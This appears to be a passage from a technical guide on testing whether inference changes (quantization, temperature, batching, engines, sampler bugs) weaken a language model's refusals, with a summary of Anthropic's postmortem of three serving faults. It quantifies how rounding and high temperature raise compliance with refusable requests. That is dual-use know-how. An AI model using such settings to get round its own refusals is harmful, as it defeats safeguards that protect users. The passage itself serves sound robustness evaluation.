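The final step is to test the combinations of changes most likely to interact. Quantization and high temperature are one such pair, because rounding can weaken the model's preference for refusal, and temperature affects how much this raises compliance. Suppose a model complies with a request 1% of the time at temperature 1, and rounding reduces the refusal's lead in score by 1. Compliance rises to 2.7% at temperature 1, an increase of 1.7 percentage points. At temperature 2, the same rounding raises it from 9.1% to 14.2%, an increase of 5.1 points. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses with or without the rounding.

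Prasad and Pal found no systematic interaction of this kind in their tests. Rounding can increase or reduce the preference for refusal, so its effects may partly cancel across prompts.

Pape and colleagues combined a change of engine with three other changes, again using the distilled DeepSeek model and the mathematics problems. At temperature 0.7, the gap between the best and worst engines was nearly the same as under greedy decoding. On another type of processor, the gap was 17.2 points, compared with 16.6 on the original. Among the four engines they could test with batches of four, it was 4.6 points, compared with 4.9 for single requests. None of these changes greatly affected the differences between engines, but the experiments measured accuracy, not refusals.

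Other combinations worth testing include a relaxed acceptance rule with a poorly aligned draft model, and a low step count with a different decoding order. The two changes in each pair affect the same decision, so testing either one alone could miss a problem they cause together.

### Faults that appear after release

A model can pass every test before release and still behave differently after its provider updates the servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that affected Claude models in August and September 2025.

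The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the system distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The second bug gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault affected the sampler. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, a compiler error could make this method drop the most probable token. An earlier fix for a separate problem, in which parts of the system compared probabilities at different precisions, had hidden the error. Engineers removed that fix because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

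Anthropic doesn't report any effect on refusals. In principle, though, a sampler that drops the top token at the start of an answer could turn a near-certain refusal into compliance, unless the next most likely token also begins a refusal.

The company's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. A test can also easily miss a rare fault by chance. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a test of 300 requests has a 9% chance of including no affected requests. If only a tenth of the affected answers are visibly wrong, the chance that the test includes no visibly wrong answers is 79%.

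Requests also weren't independent, because after one of a user's requests reached the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. A tester sending every prompt from one account could therefore see many bad answers or none. Spreading the prompts across accounts and times of day would give a more reliable estimate.

Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, despite a small loss of efficiency. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.
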